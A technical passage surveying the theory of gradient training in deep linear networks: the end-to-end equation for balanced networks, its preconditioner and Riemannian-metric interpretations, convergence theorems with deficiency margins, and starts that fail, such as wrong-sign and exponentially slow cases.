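The exact solutions described so far need squared loss and, in most cases, whitened inputs. Beyond two layers, they also need a decoupled start. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), Arora and colleagues removed all three conditions by deriving a differential equation for the end-to-end matrix $W$ alone, rather than an exact solution. The equation holds for balanced networks of any depth and makes it possible to follow the function a network computes without following its layers.

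### Why the layers normally matter

Let $L(W)$ be the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix and $\nabla L(W)$ its gradient. Applying the product rule to $W_N\cdots W_1$ and inserting gradient flow for each layer gives

$$\dot W=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,\nabla L(W)\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1).$$

The rate at which $W$ changes depends on both $W$ and how the network splits $W$ into layers. With two layers of one weight each, the gradient with respect to $W$ is multiplied by $a^2+b^2$. The weights $a=b=1$ and the weights $a=2$, $b=0.5$ both give $W=1$ and therefore the same gradient, but the multiplier is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second, so $W$ changes more than twice as fast in the second network. The equation for $W$ therefore does not close, meaning that it cannot be written in terms of $W$ alone.

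For single weights, the conserved imbalance solves this problem, since $ab$ and $b^2-a^2$ together determine $a^2+b^2$. For matrices, it may not be enough. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. One hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the other has 1 and 1. If the first unit carries the first coordinate and the second unit carries the second, $W$ is the identity. Swapping which unit carries which coordinate changes neither $W$ nor the imbalance, which is $\mathrm{diag}(-3.75,0)$ in both cases. But the rate at which the first diagonal entry of $W$ moves drops from 4.25 times its gradient to 2 times.

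### The derivation

Balance removes this ambiguity, because it gives neighbouring layers the same singular values and matching singular vectors. Cohen and Razin use this in a short proof for square layers, which writes every layer as

$$W_j=U_j\,\Sigma\,U_{j-1}^\top .$$

The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the shared singular values. When we multiply neighbouring layers, the orthogonal matrices between them cancel, which leaves

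$$W_N\cdots W_{j+1}=U_N\Sigma^{N-j}U_j^\top,\qquad W_{j-1}\cdots W_1=U_{j-1}\Sigma^{j-1}U_0^\top,\qquad W=U_N\Sigma^NU_0^\top .$$

The velocity of $W$ contains each partial product together with its own transpose, so the remaining hidden directions cancel as well:

$$(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top=U_N\Sigma^{2(N-j)}U_N^\top=(WW^\top)^{\frac{N-j}{N}},$$

$$(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)=U_0\Sigma^{2(j-1)}U_0^\top=(W^\top W)^{\frac{j-1}{N}} .$$

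A fractional power of such a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. Substituting these expressions, and reversing the order of the sum, gives the end-to-end equation:

$$\dot W=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}(WW^\top)^{\frac{j-1}{N}}\;\nabla L(W)\;(W^\top W)^{\frac{N-j}{N}} .$$

Gradient flow preserves balance, so the network only needs to be balanced at the start. Non-square layers only add rows and columns of zeros to $\Sigma$ and do not change the result.

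The hidden widths do not appear in the equation. As long as the hidden layers are wide enough for the rank of $W$, two balanced networks with the same starting $W$ and the same depth follow the same path, even if one has ten hidden units per layer and the other has a thousand.

### The equation as a preconditioner

With $N=1$ the equation is ordinary gradient flow, $\dot W=-\nabla L(W)$. At greater depth, the network transforms the gradient before following it. Optimisation researchers call such a transformation a preconditioner. Let $W$ have singular values $\sigma_r$, output directions $u_r$ and input directions $v_r$. The preconditioner multiplies the part of the gradient along $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ by

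$$\rho_r^{N-1}+\rho_r^{N-2}\rho_{r'}+\dots+\rho_{r'}^{N-1},\qquad \rho_r=\sigma_r^{2/N}.$$

For two layers this is $\sigma_r+\sigma_{r'}$. Suppose $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, so the network has learned one direction fully and the other hardly at all. The multipliers are then as follows.

| Entry of the gradient | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, strong direction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
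| Diagonal, weak direction | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0065 |
| Off-diagonal | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

A two-layer network therefore responds 100 times more strongly to an error in the direction it has already learned than to an equal error in the other direction. With three layers, the ratio is about 460. When $r=r'$, the multiplier is $N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$. For squared loss and a decoupled start, the equation therefore reduces to Saxe and colleagues' equation for the learning curve, $\dot u=Nu^{2-2/N}(s-u)$.

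The preconditioner depends on the current value of $W$, so the optimiser's behaviour depends on where the origin is, which may seem odd. Arora and colleagues justify this by noting that practitioners start training near zero. $W$ is then roughly the total movement so far, and the preconditioner favours directions in which the network has already moved. They compare this to momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier steps to the current one.

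### What the theorem needs

The derivation does not depend on the form of the loss, so it works for cross-entropy as well as squared error. It places no condition on the data, and the starting weights need not match the target. Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, states the result for an arbitrary smooth function of $W$. One example is matrix completion, where the loss involves only some entries of $W$, so many matrices fit perfectly.

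Because the equation is so general, researchers have used it to prove other theorems. Arora, Golowich and colleagues based their convergence proof on it, and later work used it to derive how fast each singular value of $W$ grows.

The theorem requires infinitely small steps and exact balance. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) objects that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy the balance condition, and instead derives explicit solutions for generic Gaussian initialisations. The imbalance of such weights is initially as large as their squares, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a good approximation early in training.

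Arora and colleagues tested this on a regression task with 2,565 examples, predicting ethanol concentration from 128 sensor features. They trained two-layer and three-layer networks from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.01, and a single-layer model with the preconditioned update derived in the theorem. The single-layer model's loss curves closely matched those of the deeper networks, both for squared error and for the fourth power of the error. Hidden layers of 1 and 100 units gave similar curves, as the equation implies.

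### Can depth speed up training?

Adding layers to a linear network does not let it represent new functions, so linear networks separate depth's effect on training from its effect on what a network can represent. Arora and colleagues used them to argue that depth can sometimes make training faster. Many researchers had believed that depth lets a network represent more functions but makes it harder to train.

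The argument is clearest for a network with one output, where $W$ is a single row $w$. The end-to-end equation becomes

$$\dot w=-\|w\|^{2-\frac2N}\Big(\nabla L(w)+(N-1)\,\mathrm{Pr}_w\nabla L(w)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Pr}_w$ projects onto the direction of $w$. The first factor acts as a learning rate that rises as the network moves away from zero. The second term amplifies the part of the gradient along $w$ by a factor of $N$.

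Both effects can help when the loss is the $p$-th power of the error with $p>2$. Take two training examples, one for each coordinate of $w$, with desired outputs $y_1$ much larger than $y_2$. A single-layer model trains the coordinates independently. Under gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the error $\Delta_i=w_i-y_i$ changes by

$$\Delta_i\leftarrow\Delta_i\,(1-\eta\,\Delta_i^{\,p-2}) .$$

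The first coordinate diverges unless $\eta$ is below $2/y_1^{p-2}$. With $p=4$ and $y_1=1000$, this limit is 0.000002, so the second coordinate barely moves. In a deep network, the coordinates share the factor $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$. As the first coordinate approaches its large target, this factor grows and speeds up the second.

Arora and colleagues derived a bound from this for $p=4$ and two layers. If the first coordinate starts at $\epsilon_1$, the preconditioned update can train the second coordinate at least $y_1/(4\epsilon_1)$ times faster than gradient descent. With $y_1=1000$ and $\epsilon_1=0.1$, that is at least 2,500 times faster.

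But the bound applies to the preconditioned update, which matches an actual two-layer network only when steps are small. The bound uses a step size that carries the first coordinate from 0.1 to 1000 in one step. In a balanced two-layer network, the same step would carry it to about 2.5 million, because of the second-order term that the theory neglects. If we instead require that the first coordinate never overshoots, a direct calculation gives the second coordinate an effective learning rate of about $2.4/y_1^2$ in the two-layer network and $1/y_1^2$ in the single-layer model, so the network's advantage is much smaller.

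The experiments give more direct support. On the ethanol task, Arora and colleagues tried learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $0.5$ for each model and kept the fastest. Depth slowed training slightly with squared error but made it much faster with fourth-power error. With fourth-power error, a three-layer network trained by plain gradient descent was also faster than a single-layer model trained by AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt their step sizes. Adam, a third such method, was considerably faster than depth alone, and adding layers to a model trained by Adam sped it up further.

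Depth did not speed up training in very deep networks with small starting weights. A four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer one was still stuck after 100,000. This follows from the equation, since $\|w\|^{2-2/N}$ is tiny when $w$ is a product of many small matrices. Adding 1 to the diagonal entries of every layer let both networks make progress immediately, and depth again sped up training. Exact identity layers are balanced, so the equation also applies to networks that start with them.

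They also tried a nonlinear network, a small image classifier for MNIST. They replaced each of its two fully connected weight matrices with a product of two matrices, which added about 250,000 parameters to the original 1.6 million and made training considerably faster. The speed-up remained when they searched over learning rates. The experiment covered only one architecture on one easy dataset, and they expected the effect of depth in nonlinear networks to vary from case to case.

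These findings are compatible with the mild slowdown that Saxe and colleagues found for squared loss. For a single mode of strength $s$ with whitened inputs, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient by $Nu^{2-2/N}$. At the solution this multiplier equals the sharpness, which limits the step size. Relative to a single layer using the same fraction of its own stable step, the deep network moves at a speed of

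$$\left(\frac{u}{s}\right)^{2-\frac2N},$$

which stays below 1 until it has learned the mode. Depth can therefore only slow training in this case. In the example where a two-layer network took about 690 steps to learn half of a mode, a single layer needs only about 69. With the fourth power, by contrast, the loss flattens as the error shrinks, so a large multiplier late in training is safe.

The slowdown may not occur in every problem with squared loss. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a benefit from depth for squared loss with a general input covariance. Its analysis does not require balance because it starts from the original form of the preconditioner, which contains the partial products of the layers.

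### No regulariser has the same effect

Adding a regulariser, a function of $W$ that penalises some solutions, also changes the path of gradient descent. Arora and colleagues proved that no regulariser can reproduce the effect of depth when there is one output, $N>2$, and the gradient of the loss is continuous near $w=0$ and non-zero at $w=0$. Under these conditions, the preconditioned gradient is not the gradient of any function of $w$.

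The proof uses the fact that a gradient field adds up to zero around every closed curve. Near the origin $\nabla L$ is almost constant, so suppose first that it equals a unit vector $e$. The preconditioned field is then

$$F(w)=\|w\|^{2-\frac2N}\left(e+(N-1)\frac{\langle e,w\rangle}{\|w\|^2}\,w\right).$$

The curve goes from $-Re$ straight to $-re$, along a half-circle of radius $r$ to $re$, straight on to $Re$, and back along a half-circle of radius $R$. On the straight parts $w$ is parallel to $e$, and the field has its full amplification by $N$. On the half-circles, the amplified part points along the radius and contributes nothing. The total is

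$$\left(\frac{2N}{3-2/N}-2\right)\left(R^{3-\frac2N}-r^{3-\frac2N}\right).$$

For $N=3$ the first bracket is $4/7$, so the integral is not zero. The real gradient approaches a constant near the origin, so on a small enough curve its deviation from that constant is too small to cancel the integral. For $N=2$ the bracket is zero and the argument fails. For a linear loss $\langle w,c\rangle$, for example, the two-layer field is the gradient of $\|w\|\langle w,c\rangle$.

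### Steepest descent with a different measure of length

Although no new loss function explains the path, a new geometry does. Steepest descent lowers the loss as much as possible per unit of distance moved, so its direction depends on how one measures distance. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small change of $W$, and can assign different lengths at different points. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, showed that the end-to-end equation is steepest descent on the original loss under such a metric. If $\mathcal A_W$ is the operation that the preconditioner performs on the gradient, the squared length of a small change $Z$ is

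$$g_W(Z,Z)=\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathcal A_W^{-1}(Z)\,Z^\top\big).$$

In a two-layer network with $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, a small change $\delta$ to the strong diagonal entry has squared length $\delta^2/2$, while the same change to the weak entry has squared length $50\,\delta^2$. Steepest descent changes the weak entry slowly because changes to it are longer in this geometry.

Bah and colleagues also found an explicit formula for the metric,

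$$g_W(Z_1,Z_2)=\frac{\sin(\pi/N)}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \mathrm{tr}\Big[(tI+WW^\top)^{-1}Z_1\,(tI+W^\top W)^{-1}Z_2^\top\Big]\,t^{1/N}\,dt ,$$

and used it to show that the metric varies smoothly enough for the flow to have exactly one solution from each start.

If $W$ does not have full rank, $\mathcal A_W$ is not invertible, because it maps $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ to zero when both singular values are zero. Bah and colleagues therefore defined the metric on the set of matrices with a fixed rank $k$. For squared loss and full-rank inputs, they proved that a balanced network that starts with rank $k$ keeps that rank at every finite time. In the limit the rank can fall but not rise, so a balanced network that starts with rank 1 can never learn the second mode of $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. Their proof constructs a second balanced network with the same end-to-end path but only $k$ units in its first hidden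 layer, which limits the rank to $k$.

An unbalanced network can gain rank. Consider a network with two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, whose product $W=ab$ has a target of 1. If it starts at $a=0$, $b=1$, then $W=0$, but gradient flow immediately increases $a$ and $W$ becomes non-zero. The balanced start with $W=0$ is $a=b=0$, and the network stays there forever.

Menon describes where this metric comes from. For square layers of width $d$, the network has $Nd^2$ weights, and balance imposes $(N-1)d(d+1)/2$ equations on them. When $W$ has full rank, the balanced weights form a curved surface, the balanced manifold, of dimension

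$$d^2+(N-1)\frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the number of entries in $W$, and the second is the number of independent rotations of the hidden layers that leave $W$ unchanged. For example, two 2 by 2 layers have eight weights, and the three balance equations leave five dimensions. Four of these determine $W$, and one corresponds to rotating the hidden layer.

Many small movements on this surface produce the same change in $W$, since one can always add a hidden rotation. Menon and Yu showed in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) that the metric gives the length of the shortest such movement, measured by ordinary distance between weights. Geometers call a map with this property a Riemannian submersion. In the scalar case, with $a=b=\sqrt u$, changing $u$ by $\delta$ requires each weight to change by $\delta/(2\sqrt u)$, so the squared distance is $\delta^2/(2u)$. This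 is $\delta^2/2$ at $u=1$ and $50\,\delta^2$ at $u=0.01$, as above. Chen (2025), in *Geodesics in the Deep Linear Network*, used the same construction to derive equations for the shortest paths between full-rank matrices.

Balanced weights also have the smallest sum of squares of all factorisations of a full-rank $W$ into square layers, as Lindsey and Menon (2025) proved in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*. In the scalar two-layer case, this sum is the speed factor $a^2+b^2$, so a balanced network changes more slowly than any other with the same product.

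### Closed equations without exact balance

Whether $W$ can have its own equation without exact balance remained partly open until 2025. In *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) call the dynamics of $W$ intrinsic if the velocity of $W$ depends only on $W$, the gradient of the loss and the starting weights. They prove that $\lambda$-balanced networks have this property.

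For two layers, the derivation needs only a quadratic equation. Suppose the imbalance is $\lambda I$ and the hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output. For a mode of strength $\sigma$, let $x$ be the squared singular value of the second layer. The squared singular value of the first is then $x-\lambda$, and since their product is $\sigma^2$,

$$x=\tfrac12\Big(\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\sigma^2}\Big).$$

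The right-hand side depends only on $W$ and the initialisation, so the equation is closed. The multiplier for a diagonal entry of the gradient is $x+(x-\lambda)=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\sigma^2}$. At $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ with $\lambda=1$, the multipliers are about 2.24 and 1.00, compared with 2 and 0.02 under exact balance, so the preference for the strong direction has almost disappeared. Dominé and colleagues had already derived this equation for hidden layers exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

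Marcotte and colleagues also proved a converse for two-layer networks. If both layers have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output, any imbalance other than a multiple of the identity prevents the equation from closing for all losses. The network with hidden units of weights $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,1)$ is an example. The question is still open for wider hidden layers, except in networks with one input and one output, where every initialisation gives a closed equation.

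At greater depth, they showed that the equation closes for square layers if each neighbouring pair has its own multiple $\lambda_jI$ as imbalance. With three layers, the squared singular value $x$ of the last layer satisfies

$$x\,(x-\lambda_2)\,(x-\lambda_2-\lambda_1)=\sigma^2 ,$$

and only one solution makes all three factors non-negative. More layers give a polynomial of higher degree, so one usually has to find $x$ numerically.

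The formula becomes explicit again in the limit of infinitely many layers, each close to the identity. For a balanced start, the sum over layers turns into an integral,

$$\dot W=-\int_0^1(WW^\top)^{1-s}\;\nabla L(W)\;(W^\top W)^{s}\,ds ,$$

and the corresponding relaxed condition only multiplies the integrand by a positive function of $s$ that the starting weights determine.

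## Convergence guarantees and the starts that fail, 2018 and 2019

The end-to-end equation gives the path a balanced network follows during training, but not where the path ends or how long it takes. In 2018 two groups proved that gradient descent with finite steps reaches the global minimum quickly from certain starts. Other results from 2018 and 2019 show how training fails from some starts and how it succeeds from others without balance.

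### Starting every layer at the identity

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, studied square networks in which every layer starts as the identity matrix. The idea comes from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If all the corrections start at zero, a linear residual network computes the identity. This start is exactly balanced, and every layer is orthogonal.

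They assumed squared loss and whitened inputs, and found that gradient descent reaches any target close enough to the identity. It also reaches any symmetric target with positive eigenvalues if the network is deep enough. In both cases, the number of steps grows only polynomially with depth and logarithmically with the accuracy required. For symmetric targets, it also grows polynomially with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

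The proof for symmetric targets is short because all layers stay equal to each other and keep the target's eigenvectors. For each eigenvalue $s$ of the target, every layer has an eigenvalue $x$ that starts at 1 and follows

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,x^{N-1}(s-x^N).$$

If $s$ is positive and the step size $\eta$ is small, $x$ moves from 1 to $s^{1/N}$ without overshooting. In a three-layer network with target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, for example, one eigenvalue of each layer rises from 1 to 1.44 and the other stays at 1.

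If $s$ is negative and the depth is even, training fails for every step size. The network's eigenvalue is $x^N$, which cannot be negative, so the loss never falls below $s^2/2$. At odd depth $x^N$ can be negative, but with small steps $x$ stalls just above zero because the gradient contains the factor $x^{N-1}$, which shrinks as $x$ approaches zero. Bartlett and colleagues showed that penalising the distance of each layer from the identity does not help.

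Gradient descent can fail even when suitable weights exist near the start. Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma had shown that a deep enough network can approximate any well-conditioned matrix with a positive determinant using layers close to the identity. One such matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,-1,1)$, a half-turn in a plane, which the network could build from many small rotations. But the target is symmetric, so the gradient favours neither clockwise nor anticlockwise rotation, and gradient descent from the identity never begins to rotate the layers.

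Bartlett and colleagues changed the algorithm for targets that need not be symmetric but satisfy $u^\top\Phi u>0$ for every non-zero vector $u$, such as rotations by less than 90 degrees. After each gradient step, the modified algorithm moves the end-to-end matrix to the nearest one that satisfies this condition with a fixed margin, then splits the result into balanced layers. This version provably converges, but it is not plain gradient descent.

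### The deficiency-margin theorem

Arora, Golowich and colleagues replaced the identity start with conditions that many starts satisfy. Their theorem also assumes squared loss on whitened data, but allows any depth and non-square layers. It has three conditions.

Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. The initial weights must be $\delta$-balanced with

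$$\delta=\frac{c^2}{256\,N^3\,\|\Phi\|_F^{2-2/N}} .$$

The initial end-to-end matrix must also satisfy

$$\|W(0)-\Phi\|_F\le\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-c$$

for some $c>0$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The number $c$ is the deficiency margin. Removing the weakest mode of $\Phi$ gives the nearest rank-deficient matrix, at distance $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$, so the condition requires the network to start closer to the target than any rank-deficient matrix by at least $c$.

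If the step size satisfies

$$\eta\le\frac{c^{\,4-2/N}}{6144\,N^3\,\|\Phi\|_F^{\,6-4/N}},$$

then gradient descent brings the loss from $\ell(0)$ to at most $\epsilon$ within

$$\frac{1}{\eta\,c^{\,2-2/N}}\,\ln\frac{\ell(0)}{\epsilon}$$

steps.

The proof is simple for exact balance and gradient flow. The preconditioner from the end-to-end equation multiplies each part of the gradient by at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)^{2-2/N}$. The gradient is $W-\Phi$, so

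$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|W-\Phi\|_F^2\;\le\;-\,\sigma_{\min}(W)^{2-\frac2N}\,\|W-\Phi\|_F^2 .$$

This bound would be useless if $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ could approach zero, and the margin prevents that. The loss never increases, so $W$ never gets farther from $\Phi$ than it was at the start. Changing a matrix by a given distance lowers its smallest singular value by at most that distance, and therefore

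$$\sigma_{\min}(W)\ge\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-\|W-\Phi\|_F\ge c .$$

The loss then falls at least as fast as $e^{-2c^{2-2/N}t}$. The network also avoids every saddle, because the end-to-end matrix at a saddle lacks at least one mode and so is rank-deficient.

Cohen and Razin extend this argument to any strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The margin condition then requires the initial loss to be lower than the loss of every matrix whose smallest singular value is $c$ or less.

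Finite steps make the proof harder because each step slightly changes the imbalance. Arora, Golowich and colleagues bound this change by a constant times $\eta^2$ times the squared error. Because the error shrinks geometrically, the changes add up to at most a constant times $\eta$. If the step size is small enough, the imbalance never exceeds $2\delta$, which keeps the layers balanced enough for a weaker version of the inequality to hold.

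### How far the bound is from practice

For three layers, one output, a target of norm 1 and a margin of $c=0.5$, the theorem allows an imbalance of up to about $3.6\times10^{-5}$ and a step size of up to about $6\times10^{-7}$. It guarantees convergence within about 4.2 million steps times the logarithm of the initial loss divided by the required loss. If the network starts at distance 0.5 from the target and must reach a loss of $10^{-5}$, the bound is about 40 million steps.

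In experiments by Arora, Golowich and colleagues, three-layer networks reached the same accuracy on a target of norm 1 in a few hundred steps or fewer. The small step size explains most of the gap. For the same example, the gradient-flow version of the theorem guarantees convergence within about 12 units of time. That would take about 120 steps of size 0.1, which is well within the stable range at a balanced solution, where the sharpness is 3.

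The margin condition restricts the theorem more than the step size does. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, $W$ must start less than 1 away from the target. The zero matrix is 3.16 away and the identity is 2 away, so the theorem covers neither a near-zero start nor an identity start. However, Bartlett and colleagues proved that a deep enough network starting at the identity does reach this target.

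Arora, Golowich and colleagues calculate that, when training starts at the identity, their conditions hold for any target less than 0.5 from the identity. The corresponding proof by Bartlett and colleagues covers targets at a distance of at most about 0.037.

A near-zero start can satisfy the margin condition only if the target has a single mode, as it does when the network has one output. The initial distance to the target is close to $\|\Phi\|_F$, which equals $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$ if the target has a single mode and exceeds it otherwise.

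### Random balanced starts

Drawing each layer's weights separately makes it hard to satisfy both conditions. Small weights are nearly balanced, but their product and the margin are both tiny, while large weights make both conditions harder to meet. For networks with one output, Arora, Golowich and colleagues showed that suitable Gaussian weights give a positive margin with probability close to one half, but it was not known how often they meet both conditions at once.

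They therefore proposed a procedure that guarantees balance:

1. Draw a random matrix $A$ of the size of the end-to-end matrix.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition $A=U\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Set the last layer to $U\Sigma^{1/N}$, the first to $\Sigma^{1/N}V^\top$ and all the others to $\Sigma^{1/N}$, adding zeros where a layer is larger.

The product is $A$, and neighbouring layers are exactly balanced.

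For a network with one output and Gaussian entries in $A$, choose any probability below one half. The theorem guarantees that this start leads to the global minimum with at least that probability if the network has enough inputs and the entries are small enough. For example, the probability is at least 0.25 with 100 inputs and a standard deviation of at most one thousandth of the target's norm.

The limit of one half comes from the margin condition. With one output, $W$ is a vector, and a small random vector is closer to the target than the origin is only if it points roughly towards the target. But gradient flow does not usually fail from the other half of the starts. Near the origin, a balanced two-layer network obeys

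$$\dot r=2sr\cos\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=-s\sin\theta ,$$

where $r$ is the length of $W$, $\theta$ is its angle to the target and $s$ is the target's norm. The angle shrinks unless $W$ points exactly away from the target, and $r\sin^2\theta$ stays constant. A vector that starts at 120 degrees therefore loses only a quarter of its length before it begins to grow.

Arora, Golowich and colleagues tested the procedure on the ethanol data, this time with whitened inputs. They used networks with three or eight weight matrices and hidden layers of 32 units. For every standard deviation, they searched over learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to 1 and recorded the fastest convergence to within $10^{-5}$ of the lowest possible loss.

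When the layers were drawn separately from a Gaussian, the three-layer network trained quickly within a range of standard deviations and orders of magnitude more slowly outside it. The eight-layer network had only a narrow usable range, outside which training often failed to finish within a million steps. With the balanced procedure, both networks converged quickly at virtually every standard deviation tried, though the three-layer network was slightly faster. Balanced starts also did better in a similar test on a small nonlinear image classifier.

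These experiments do not isolate the effect of balance. The standard deviation describes the entries of each layer in the Gaussian runs, but the entries of the product in the balanced runs. Halving the standard deviation therefore divides the product by 256 in an eight-layer Gaussian network but only by 2 in a balanced one. The wider usable range may come largely from setting the size of the product directly. Comparing balanced and unbalanced layers with the same product would separate the two effects.

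### In what sense the conditions are necessary

Arora, Golowich and colleagues call balance and the margin necessary, meaning that training may fail if either is missing. They prove this with one family of counterexamples for each condition. Both families consist of networks of even depth with equal layer widths.

In the counterexamples without balance, half of the layers start very large and the other half very small, so that the product still has the required margin. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer and a target of 1 could start at $a=90$ and $b=0.009$, so that $ab=0.81$. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises $b$ to about 1.7 and the product to about 155. The next step sends $b$ to about $-1380$, and the weights keep growing.

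With a step size of 0.0001, the same start reaches a loss of $10^{-5}$ in three steps. The counterexample therefore depends on fixing the step size before choosing the start. For every step size, some unbalanced start diverges, so no single step size is safe for all unbalanced starts with a given margin. A particular unbalanced start can still converge with a suitable step size.

Without a margin, a balanced start can fail at every step size. Bartlett and colleagues give a counterexample with an identity start, even depth and a symmetric target that has a negative eigenvalue.

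Both conditions are therefore needed for a theorem of this generality, but many starts that violate one or both of them still succeed.

### How balance preserves a wrong sign

The smallest example of the second failure is the loss $\frac12(ab+1)^2$, where the target for the product $u=ab$ is $-1$. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) uses this loss, without the factor of one half, to give an example of a start from which training never reaches the minimum. If $a=b>0$ at the start, the network is balanced but $u$ has the wrong sign. As in the retrained networks of Braun and colleagues, $u$ decays towards zero without crossing it, and the network converges to the saddle at $(0,0)$.

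If the imbalance $\lambda=b^2-a^2$ is not zero, the product obeys

$$\dot u=-\sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\;(u+1).$$

At $u=0$ the product now moves at speed $|\lambda|$ and becomes negative. The smaller weight changes sign, while the larger one never reaches zero. From $(0.999,\,1.001)$, where $\lambda=0.004$, the product reaches $-0.5$ after about 6.6 units of time. If the imbalance is a thousand times smaller, this takes about 13.5 units. Almost any imbalance therefore lets a two-layer network escape, and the delay grows only logarithmically as the imbalance shrinks.

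A balanced network fails when its product starts with the wrong sign, because it cannot correct that sign. Balance alone does not cause failure, since the balanced start $a=-b$ leads straight to a solution.

For larger square matrices, the sign of the determinant matters. Bah and colleagues proved that, under gradient flow, a balanced network that starts with full rank keeps it at every finite time, so its determinant stays nonzero and cannot change sign. If the target's determinant has the opposite sign, the network cannot reach the target. When the balanced procedure draws a square matrix $A$ with independent Gaussian entries, the signs differ with probability one half. A positive margin rules this out, because every matrix on the straight line from $W(0)$ to $\Phi$ then has full rank, so the two determinants have the same sign.

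Matching determinants do not always guarantee convergence. In the half-turn example, the identity and the target both have determinant 1, but symmetry prevents the network from reaching the target.

### Exponential time in networks of width one

Almost any imbalance lets a two-layer network escape the saddle quickly, but deep networks can take much longer. Shamir studied networks with one weight per layer and losses of the form $f(w_1w_2\cdots w_N)$, where $f$ satisfies mild conditions that hold for squared loss with target $-1$. Shamir proved that, from two common kinds of start, the number of steps needed to get close to the minimum grows exponentially with depth.

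Xavier initialisation chooses the variance of the weights so that the scale of the signal stays constant on average from layer to layer. At width one, the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Although their average square is 1, their average absolute value is smaller, about 0.8 for Gaussian weights, so products of many weights are usually tiny. The product of 50 Gaussian weights typically has absolute value about $10^{-14}$.

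The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is just as small. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient stays small throughout a region around the start that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave. The start lies in such a region with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as depth grows. The problem remains even if the step size grows exponentially with depth, as long as the rate is slow enough.

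The other kind of start sets all weights close to 1, as in a residual network. For target $-1$, the weights initially decrease together, and they stay close to one another because gradient descent nearly conserves the differences between their squares. By the time they reach about 0.7, the product of 50 weights is about $2\times10^{-8}$ and progress almost stops. Eventually one weight becomes negative, then the others grow and the network converges. The start is nearly balanced and has the wrong sign, as in the two-layer example, but the region around the saddle is much flatter in a deep network.

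Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for squared loss with a negative target. If the product of the initial weights is larger than the target, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges in a number of steps at most exponential in depth, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The theorem requires the absolute values of the initial weights to differ from each other by at least a small amount, so no two neighbouring layers of a width-one network can be exactly balanced.

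The balanced procedure of Arora, Golowich and colleagues sets the end-to-end matrix directly, so it avoids the tiny products of Xavier initialisation. At width one, with a single input, the product still has a 50% chance of starting with the wrong sign.

To find out whether wider networks have the same problem, Shamir trained networks of 25 by 25 matrices on the target $-I$, with depths from 2 to 8 and 50 runs for each setting. The step size was 0.001, and each run ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. Shamir compared three starts:

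| Start | Variance of the random entries | Growth of training time with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | $1/25$ | appears exponential |
| Identity plus noise | $1/(25N)$ | no exponential growth seen |
| Identity plus smaller noise | $1/(25N)^2$ | appears exponential |

The last two rows show how much the amount of noise matters. Shamir suggests that a matrix can avoid the flattest region by going around the zero matrix, whereas a single number has to pass through zero to change sign. For this target, the matrix still has to pass through some rank-deficient matrix, because the identity has determinant 1 and $-I$ has determinant $-1$ when the width is 25. In further experiments with other losses, exponential times were uncommon. The experiments therefore show that slow training can occur in wider networks, but not that it is typical.

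### Guarantees without balance or a margin

Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, avoided the saddle by using an unbalanced initialisation. They set the last layer to zero and every other layer to the identity, which makes the end-to-end matrix zero and leaves no deficiency margin for a non-zero target. The last two layers have imbalance $-I$, and all other neighbouring pairs are balanced.

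The conserved imbalances again give a short proof for gradient flow. Let $P=W_{N-1}\cdots W_1$ be the product of all layers except the last. The conservation laws imply

$$PP^\top=(I+W_N^\top W_N)^{N-1},$$

so no singular value of $P$ ever falls below 1. The gradient for the last layer is $(W-\Phi)P^\top$, and its norm is therefore at least $\|W-\Phi\|_F$. As a result, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$, for every square target and at any depth.

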